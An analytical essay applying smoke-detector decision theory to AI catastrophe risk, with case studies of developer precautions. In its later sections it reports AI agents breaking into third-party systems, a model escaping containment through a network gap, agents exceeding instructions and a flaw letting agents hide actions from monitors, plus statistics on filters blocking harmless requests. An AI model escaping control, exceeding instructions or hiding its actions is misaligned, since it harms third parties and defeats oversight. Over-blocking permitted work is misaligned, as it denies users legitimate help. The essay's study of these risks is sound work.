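The estimates differ so much partly because they are for different outcomes. A severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, whereas a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people. Multiplying the 21.5% by the harm of human extinction combines the probability of one event with the harm of another. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a leader of the Delphi study says that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. But Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise experts' beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions could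 move some risks across the 10% line they use for comparison.

Some critics doubt that such numbers belong in a calculation. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, observe that a sound probability usually comes from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense,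 because more observations are unlikely to settle whether one will happen.

For someone who has to act immediately, a 2% risk justifies the same response whether or not research could later resolve it. If there is time, whether research could resolve it matters a lot, because the best first response to a speculative risk is to find out more. With the asteroid, that meant taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research on AI risks and to monitor how people use AI and how it fails.

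They also argue that the risk is low because organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be sent back to the workshop for repair. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can handle by examining the system's internals and using other AI to detect deception.

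Events since then have given this view mixed support. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the national security survey closed just before an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous AI agent broke into a third party's infrastructure. Developers' precautions had not prevented the break-in, but the failure came to light while it was still far from catastrophic, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

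Other sceptics cite what AI researchers say when they aren't asked for a probability. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, and 87% thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for probabilities hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. An earlier survey, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises, found that half of researchers put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more.

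These two results are compatible. A researcher who is sure that AI will spread misinformation, and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity, might name misinformation as the greater worry. That 5% is enough for the smoke detector argument. A smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be complacent because they don't know the arguments, or they may not have studied the arguments because the danger seemed far-fetched.

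Unusually, the national security survey asked people for their thresholds as well as their estimates of the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes the threshold as the probability of catastrophe at which respondents would still push to maintain American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own threshold. An estimate of 5% alone doesn't show whether someone thinks an alarm is justified, since one person may accept a 10% risk for the sake of that leadership and another only 1%.

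### What a false alarm forfeits

The premise that a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm is fairly easy to defend, at least for the largest catastrophes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce the risk could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades.

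This is the basic rule in another form. Spending 5% of GDP a year for 20 years adds up to one year's GDP, or roughly $90,000 per person. Dividing that by $10 million gives a threshold of 0.9%, just under the 1% risk. This assumes the spending removes the risk entirely. In most scenarios in Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That shows what the country was willing to give up, though it may have been too much.

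The premise that responding to an alarm does limited harm is more doubtful, because AI may also save lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argues that companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

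In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will eventually die without it. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

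About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If superintelligence would end all death, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than it would lose only if the delay lowered the probability that everyone dies by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of deaths, the reduction would only need to exceed roughly 0.075 points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the risk from 10% to 8% should therefore wait in either case. If they think it would reduce the risk only to 9.5%, they should wait if superintelligence would prevent a tenth of deaths, but not if it would end all death.

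This calculation gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but little from a delay. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that the calculation omits important factors and does not settle which timing would be best overall. The mathematician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery assumes a patient who has agreed to the operation, but nobody has asked the 8 billion people whose lives would be at risk.

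A false alarm can also divert attention. Critics quoted in Scientific American say that speculative scenarios distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Price replies that regulators have to deal with both, and that early decisions about a technology can constrain later ones. This reply is convincing for measures that help with both kinds of risk, but a regulator with 20 inspectors still has to decide how many to assign to each. Price gives no evidence about how much attention one problem takes from the other.

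### How much a response prevents

The basic rule assumes full protection. Suppose instead that a response prevents a share e of the harm. Responding then has an expected cost of

R + p(1 − e)H,

while doing nothing has an expected cost of pH. Responding is better when R is less than peH, so the rule becomes:

**respond when p > R/(eH).**

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a response costs, the thresholds are:

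| Share of harm prevented (e) | Respond when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | never worthwhile |

An ineffective response can therefore be a mistake even when the stakes are enormous and the danger is fairly likely. In the last row, responding would cause losses as large as those it prevented, even if the danger were certain.

In the Delphi study, experts estimated each risk twice, first assuming no new precautions and then assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For dangerous capabilities, the probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12%, which puts e at about 44%. It fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, or racing between developers. Their estimates imply that such efforts would prevent about half of the catastrophes.

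That estimate applies to everyone's efforts together, so a single company or measure would presumably achieve much less. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the efforts only briefly, and they admit that participants may have imagined quite different policies. The largest risks could also fall by more because they started higher.

Models of particular delays show that a response can have much less effect than its size suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while the company's other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research does more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126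 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use versions of the same model, from the AI Futures Project, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

Even a long delay prevents harm only if people use the time well. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an international agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If one company stops and its rivals continue, one of them may create the same danger at nearly the same time.

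The share e can also be negative. One of the signatories warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Narayanan and Kapoor think most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few organisations do make things worse. If thousands of products depend on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, and only a few companies' researchers can study the model closely enough to make it safer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify such restrictions, because a more probable catastrophe makes a harmful response worse.

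### A ladder of responses

Responses to AI risk range from publishing a blog post to stopping an industry, and each has its own threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, ten times the financial loss that the Delphi study counted as catastrophic. The costs and effects below are invented for illustration. Each step's cost and protection include those of the steps above it, and the last step is a year-long halt by all leading companies.

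| Response | Total cost (R) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Better than nothing above | Better than the previous step above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | $1 million | 1% | 0.01% | – |
| Run more tests | $20 million | 5% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Delay a release | $2 billion | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Halt training | $200 billion | 50% | 40% | 50% |

A drastic measure looks more attractive when compared with doing nothing than when compared with the next cheaper measure. For example, delaying a release would prevent $100 billion of harm if the danger were real, so it is better than doing nothing when the probability of danger is above 2%. But testing alone would prevent $50 billion of that harm. Delay would prevent the other $50 billion for an extra $1.98 billion, so it is better than testing alone only when the probability is above about 4%.

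The right rate of false alarms differs among the four responses. The highest justified share of false alarms falls from 1 − R/H with full protection to 1 − R/(eH) with partial protection. Warnings are better than silence even if 99.99% prove false, but halts do more harm than good if more than 60% prove unnecessary. The harm done by a warning should also include any loss of trust in later ones, which could considerably raise the probability of danger needed to justify it.

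The ladder also shows when disagreement about probability matters. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both want more tests but not a halt, so they disagree only about delaying the release. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, every threshold falls to a tenth of what it was, so the first person should favour a delay and the second a halt.

If a halt by one company costs $20 billion and prevents 1% of a $1 trillion harm, the threshold probability is 200%, so the company should never stop alone for this reason. To address this problem, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current, safe applications available. The plan relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Such an agreement would raise the cost of halting (R) as well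 as the share of harm prevented (e), since far more companies would have to stop.

The burden of proof should also change along the ladder. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Testing an AI model is like examining a patient with chest pain, while forbidding a company to train one is more like a conviction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They see no clear way to put a price on violating that principle, so a calculation in dollars may understate R for any compulsory measure.

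There is more agreement about the least demanding measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens with AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, looks for measures that have benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Both favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. If such a measure does at least as much good as harm without any catastrophe, R is zero or less and the case for the measure doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe.

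For a halt in training, the result can depend almost entirely on the assumptions. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, and that each life is worth $1 million, a tenth of the American figure. H is then $800 trillion, and the threshold for the $200 billion halt falls to 0.05%, below even the 0.08% that the median expert gave for 2030 if AI progress is slow. But if a year's delay also forfeits cures that would have prevented a tenth of the world's deaths, R rises to $6.2 trillion and the threshold to 1.6%. If, in addition, the halt prevents only 5% of the harm instead of 50%, the threshold is 16%. The median expert's 1% for 2030 under rapid progress is well within the range from 0.05% to 16%, so using the smoke detector argument to decide whether to halt training would require much better estimates of the harm a halt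 would prevent and the benefits it would forfeit.

### If the harm is infinite

If human extinction is infinitely bad, as some people believe, the threshold R/(eH) falls to zero for any response that helps at all. A detector with that threshold responds to every cue, so its alarms don't distinguish danger from safety.

This happens gradually as the harm grows. The figures below assume full protection, a d′ of 2 and a danger present in 1% of situations.

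| Harm of a miss | Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Probability of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100R | 84% | 16% | 5.1% |
| 1,000R | 98% | 56% | 1.7% |
| 10,000R | 99.95% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000R | almost 100% | 99.98% | 1.0% |

In the last row, hearing the alarm doesn't change the probability of danger, which was already 1%. The evidence behind the alarm may still be informative, so a stated probability would be more useful than the alarm.

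Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's Wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite sacrifice. Applied to extinction, it would justify closing every hospital in the world to reduce the risk by one in a trillion. It can also support opposite conclusions. Halting AI might prevent extinction, but it might also cause it, for example if only advanced AI could have stopped a terrible pandemic. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the difference between two infinities is undefined. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that cost-benefit analysis with infinities "tends to lead to absurd conclusions".

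One reply to the comparison with Pascal is that the case for caution does not need infinite harm. Jones counts only people alive now and still finds that large spending is justified. Price gives a finite threshold for taking a risk seriously, although he offers it only as an upper bound and never says what probability would be too low to bother with. Defenders can add that the probabilities are not tiny, since people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than the 1% to 10% in many AI forecasts. This second point holds only if the forecasts are meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

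Another reply is to count extinction on both sides and choose the action that makes it least likely overall. This removes the contradiction that arises when a halt might either prevent extinction or cause it. But a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of extinction would still outweigh any finite sacrifice. Putting an upper limit on H avoids that result, though it implies that beyond some point additional deaths make a catastrophe no worse.

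A very large finite harm causes almost the same difficulty. Suppose future generations bring the number of lives at stake to 10 quadrillion, and a response does as much harm as the loss of a million lives. If the response were fully effective, it would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 10 billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, and an error in the reasoning is far more likely than the danger. With stakes this high, R hardly affects the decision, which depends almost entirely on whether the response makes the catastrophe less likely or more likely. The two camps disagree about which of these a ban on widely available AI models would do.

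## Precautions AI developers have taken and how to judge them

AI companies have already taken precautions, from holding back a model to halting training, without good estimates of the probabilities and costs that the rule requires. But the amount of evidence they acted on and how much they gave up roughly indicate their thresholds for acting.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fluently for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

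The evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous was mainly text the model had written. Nobody had yet misused it, and OpenAI admitted at the time that it was not sure withholding the full model was the right decision. The delay did little harm, though most outside researchers could not study the full model for nine months, and some of them complained.

The delay could not have prevented much either, because GPT-2 relied on published methods. In August two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Their release shortened the wait for anyone who wanted to misuse such a model from nine months to six.

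OpenAI did use the time to gather evidence, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In one survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the next smaller version, which was already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. When OpenAI released it, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

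### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the company applied those protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before establishing that the model needed them. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not clearly rule out the danger for this model, though it had for earlier ones. In effect, Anthropic had begun to apply the protections when it lacked good evidence that a model was safe, rather than waiting for evidence that it was dangerous.

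Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Better plans do not show that anyone could have carried them out, but the result left that possibility open.

The protections included more than 100 security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They also included filters, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. But if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic feared, they could have prevented a mass killing, at least by someone who could not get the same help elsewhere.

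Other developers came to reason similarly. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, according to an *OpenAI* report mainly about cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025).

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons (WPLG, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that the users included several scientists and state-backed research groups. So some people do seek this kind of help. But in 2025 Anthropic had novices in mind, not trained scientists, and these attempts do not show how much Claude Opus 4 could have helped anyone.

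### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

Filters are the easiest of these precautions to assess, because they make the same kind of decision millions of times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the type that Anthropic went on to use. The filter reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version.

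Real misuse is so rare in ordinary traffic that these figures are close to false-alarm rates. A higher threshold could have produced the improvement, but it would also have caused more misses. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the later version without finding a jailbreak that worked on most forbidden questions, so at least some of the improvement probably came from better sensitivity.

To see what these rates mean for users, suppose one request in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse and the filter catches 95% of those attempts. Both figures are invented. Ten million requests would then include 100 real attempts, and the filter would stop 95 of them.

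| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Blocked per real attempt | False share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 380 | 99.8% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 50 | 98% |

These figures are for requests rather than people. If false alarms struck at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of being blocked at least once at the lower rate. In practice, a biologist may trigger the filter every week, while someone who uses the model to write birthday messages never does. If each blocked request came from a different person, the filter would inconvenience 50 harmless users for each real attempt. If the same few researchers sent most of the blocked requests, it would affect fewer people but harm each of them more.

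Whether 50 is too many depends on what a block prevents. Suppose one attempt in a million would otherwise lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so that stopping an attempt is worth $1 million on average. The filter blocks about 53 harmless requests for each attempt it stops. Even if every false alarm wastes $1,000 of a scientist's time, that is about $53,000 per attempt stopped, and the filter is worthwhile. But if 99% of the blocked attackers could get equally good help from another model, stopping an attempt is worth only $10,000 on average, and the filter wastes more than it saves.

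In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to curb false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

We can learn almost nothing about safety from that 85% cut. In the example with a 0.05% false-alarm rate, it would reduce the blocks from about 5,100 to about 760. Only 95 of the original blocks were correct, so the total could fall by that much whether the looser filter still caught all 95 of those attempts or none of them. To find out how many it catches, Anthropic would have to test it on known examples of misuse.

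### A pause after an escape

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed actual incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also began requiring staff to pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI therefore treats unresolved alerts as real. The extra safety monitoring increased computing during development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

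The next serious alert came on 20 September. A research model in a restricted environment used a gap in the network filtering to reach an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A lower alert threshold would not have helped, because the monitor had already raised the alert and OpenAI needed a more reliable way to act on it.

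On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause delayed its most advanced work by about six days. The company also abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run. The pause could have prevented a second escape through the same gap or a similar one, perhaps by a model with a more harmful goal than answering a question.

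Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, so the pause did some good regardless of how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

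OpenAI has also made its response faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses. Reuters reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

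OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Three days before training resumed, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document why a frontier run is safe before continuing it. Under such a rule, a lack of alarms would no longer be enough to let training go ahead. OpenAI hopes that this documentation will eventually become a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used in aviation and nuclear power, though it accepts that AI's unpredictability makes equal rigour difficult.

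### A delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic acted on weaker evidence. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay.

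Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was to last at least six weeks and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from advancing its models' capabilities, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

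The delay does little to slow AI in general. Lifland's median estimate of the slowdown is two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. He expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. If the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock point out that even this is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might bring.

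But the delay could have benefits that the figure of two to three days doesn't capture. Amodei's main purpose was to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. If better security is in place before the model exists, the delay could prevent a theft even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. Judging that benefit would require an estimate of how likely a theft was before and after the security improvements, which would be hard to publish without helping thieves.

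Amodei's threshold for a complete stop is much higher. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Lifland thinks the evidence already justifies a pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

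### When nothing happens

Weather forecasters can soon tell whether a tornado warning was false, because a tornado forms whether or not people take shelter. But a precaution against AI can prevent the event that would have shown it was needed. If no harm follows, there may have been no danger, the precaution may have worked, or the danger may not have arrived yet.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of harm can reveal. Suppose that, if the danger is real and nobody responds, there is a probability t that it would have done visible harm by now. Suppose also that the response has a probability e of preventing that harm. The probability of seeing no harm so far, if the danger is real, is then

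1 − t(1 − e).

If there is no danger, the probability of seeing no harm is 1. By Bayes' rule, the absence of harm therefore multiplies the odds of a real danger by 1 − t(1 − e). For someone who initially thought the danger 20% likely to be real, the results are:

| Chance that the response works (e) | Chance that harm would have appeared by now (t) | Probability of a real danger after no harm |
|---|---|---|
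| 0% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 19% |

In the first row, people took a useless precaution and waited long enough for any harm to appear, so the lack of harm is strong evidence of a false alarm. In the last two, the estimate hardly changes, either because the precaution probably worked or because it is too early to tell. A sceptic who says "nothing happened" and a defender who says "because we acted" may both be inferring far too much from the same year without harm.

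Amodei's view of risk makes this problem harder. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers build AI, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, we should expect years without a catastrophe whether developers are carefully managing a serious danger or the danger was never serious.

Other evidence can distinguish the three explanations. The best evidence of a false alarm is that no harm occurs after people remove the precaution, or in a comparable place that never had it, for long enough that harm would probably have appeared. Tests showing that a system lacks the feared ability can establish the same thing sooner. Evidence that a precaution worked would include a blocked attempt that would probably have succeeded, a flaw that an agent would otherwise have exploited, or harm from similar systems without the protection. Finding an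 attempt or a flaw isn't enough by itself, because many attempts would have failed anyway and many flaws are never exploited.

A danger that has not arrived can't leave such traces. People who warn of one can still say in advance what they expect and by what date. For example, they might predict that models which pass a particular test will let novices complete a particular dangerous task. If a model passes the test and novices still fail, the warning was wrong. Without such a condition, anyone can defend a warning indefinitely by saying it is still too early.

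### Which alarms can be scored

GPT-2 is the clearest false alarm. The full model has been public since November 2019, so OpenAI's precaution cannot explain why the widespread deception the company feared has not occurred in the years since. Its fears about later models were partly right. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its models, though none had gained a significant audience through them.

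A decision can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. OpenAI gave up little by waiting to release the model, and it could not have known in February 2019 how the model would be used. Its assumption that waiting would offer much protection was weaker, because others could build the same model within months.

It is not yet clear whether the May 2025 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were a false alarm. Anthropic's later reports confirm that some people try to misuse its models for dangerous biology, but they do not establish that Claude Opus 4 could have made the difference between failure and success. Controlled laboratory trials with harmless substitutes could help settle this by testing whether novices with the model's help can carry out the difficult steps, not just describe them. Models that anyone can download and run without filters also provide a comparison. But few people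 want to build biological weapons, and those who do may need years, so a short period without an attack would be weak evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

OpenAI's alert of 20 September was a true alarm about containment, since the model had reached the internet. The pause that followed was also justified as a search for other weaknesses, because the tests found some. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented serious harm. The model was only looking for an answer to a question, and it is unclear whether a later model would have found the remaining flaws or used them to do damage.

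Reuters also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That makes further incidents more plausible, but most of the activity may have been minor. In the cases involving American government websites that OpenAI disclosed in September, the agents exceeded their instructions but apparently revealed no nonpublic information.

Anthropic's delay is not yet over, so it is too early to judge. Finding and fixing a serious security weakness during those weeks would suggest the delay was useful. If the company found nothing, its security may have been good enough already, or its search may have missed a weakness. An outside team could help distinguish these two possibilities by trying to steal the weights before and after the security work.

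### Exaggeration and marketing

Since GPT-2, critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton objected in 2019 that OpenAI was acting as if its technology were special, when many others in the field were doing similar work. Withholding a model also suggests that it is remarkably powerful, which is good publicity. OpenAI answered that withholding GPT-2 was an experiment, and that researchers would eventually need norms for deciding what to publish.

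People now have the same suspicion about warnings of much greater dangers. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the familiar charge that Amodei stokes public fear to protect Anthropic's market position or slow its competitors. President Donald Trump also believes fears about AI are overblown, according to Condon, and said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

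Amodei acknowledged in his first essay on pacing that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping regulation to suit itself). He answers that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times has little choice.

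Amodei also says openly that safety brings commercial advantages. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is part of what he calls a "race to the top". A precaution can therefore be sincere and also help recruitment, so a warning is not shown to be false just because the company benefits from it.

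A precaution is weaker evidence of danger when the company benefits from announcing it. Suppose a company would announce a precaution 90% of the time if it had found a real danger, and 60% of the time if it had not, because the announcement is good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an outsider who thought the danger 5% likely should raise that to about 7%. If the precaution were so expensive that the company would take it only 10% of the time without a real danger, but still 90% of the time with one, the ratio would be 9 and the outsider's estimate should rise to about 32%.

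It is hard to say how much Anthropic's delay cost. The company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), so investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss. But the essay contained several other proposals, and the shares had been volatile. OpenAI had also lost time to its own pauses, which made slowing down less risky for Anthropic.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time for later stages of training that it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false statement as public as this one. Neither had evidence about Anthropic's original schedule, which would largely settle the question. The evaluators Anthropic has given employee-like access to might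 be able to check the schedule.

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the companies' actions are far too weak for the danger they describe. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. Häggström, a mathematician, had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but after reading about Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait he revised this to 85. He thinks the car should stop. The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment.

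Both complaints can be true, since a company could exaggerate a danger for publicity while doing too little about the part that is real. But they require different evidence. Critics who think the danger is exaggerated need to show that the feared capabilities are missing or that the safeguards make no difference. Critics who think the response is too weak need to show that a stronger one would prevent enough additional harm to justify the benefits lost.

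## How AI danger differs from the dangers that shaped animal defences

Under the smoke detector principle, a response is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above R/H. This arithmetic applies to any decision, but biology also gives us a reason to think that an animal's threshold is about right. Some of the differences between AI and dangers such as lions and toxins only change the probability, the values of R and H, or the sensitivity of the detector, and people can allow for them. Other differences remove the reason for trusting a threshold or make lowering it useless, and in those cases the comparison with animals no longer holds.

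### Learning from deaths

Some impalas startle more easily than others, and their young inherit part of this difference. Predators kill more of the impalas that wait too long to run, while those that run too often eat less and raise fewer offspring. Over many generations, the population's threshold for running moves toward the level that produces the most descendants, even though no impala knows how likely it is that a lion is nearby.

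Natural selection can tune an animal's alarm threshold because it averages over a very large number of animals. Suppose that one threshold gives an impala a 1% chance of being killed in a year and another gives it a 2% chance. Among 10,000 animals with each threshold, about 100 will die with the first and 200 with the second, a difference far too large to be luck. But a single animal will probably survive the year with either threshold, so its survival is only very weak evidence for the safer one (a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01). Humanity is like that single animal when a danger could kill everyone. Surviving another year is almost no evidence that our threshold is right, and after a miss nobody would be left to correct it.

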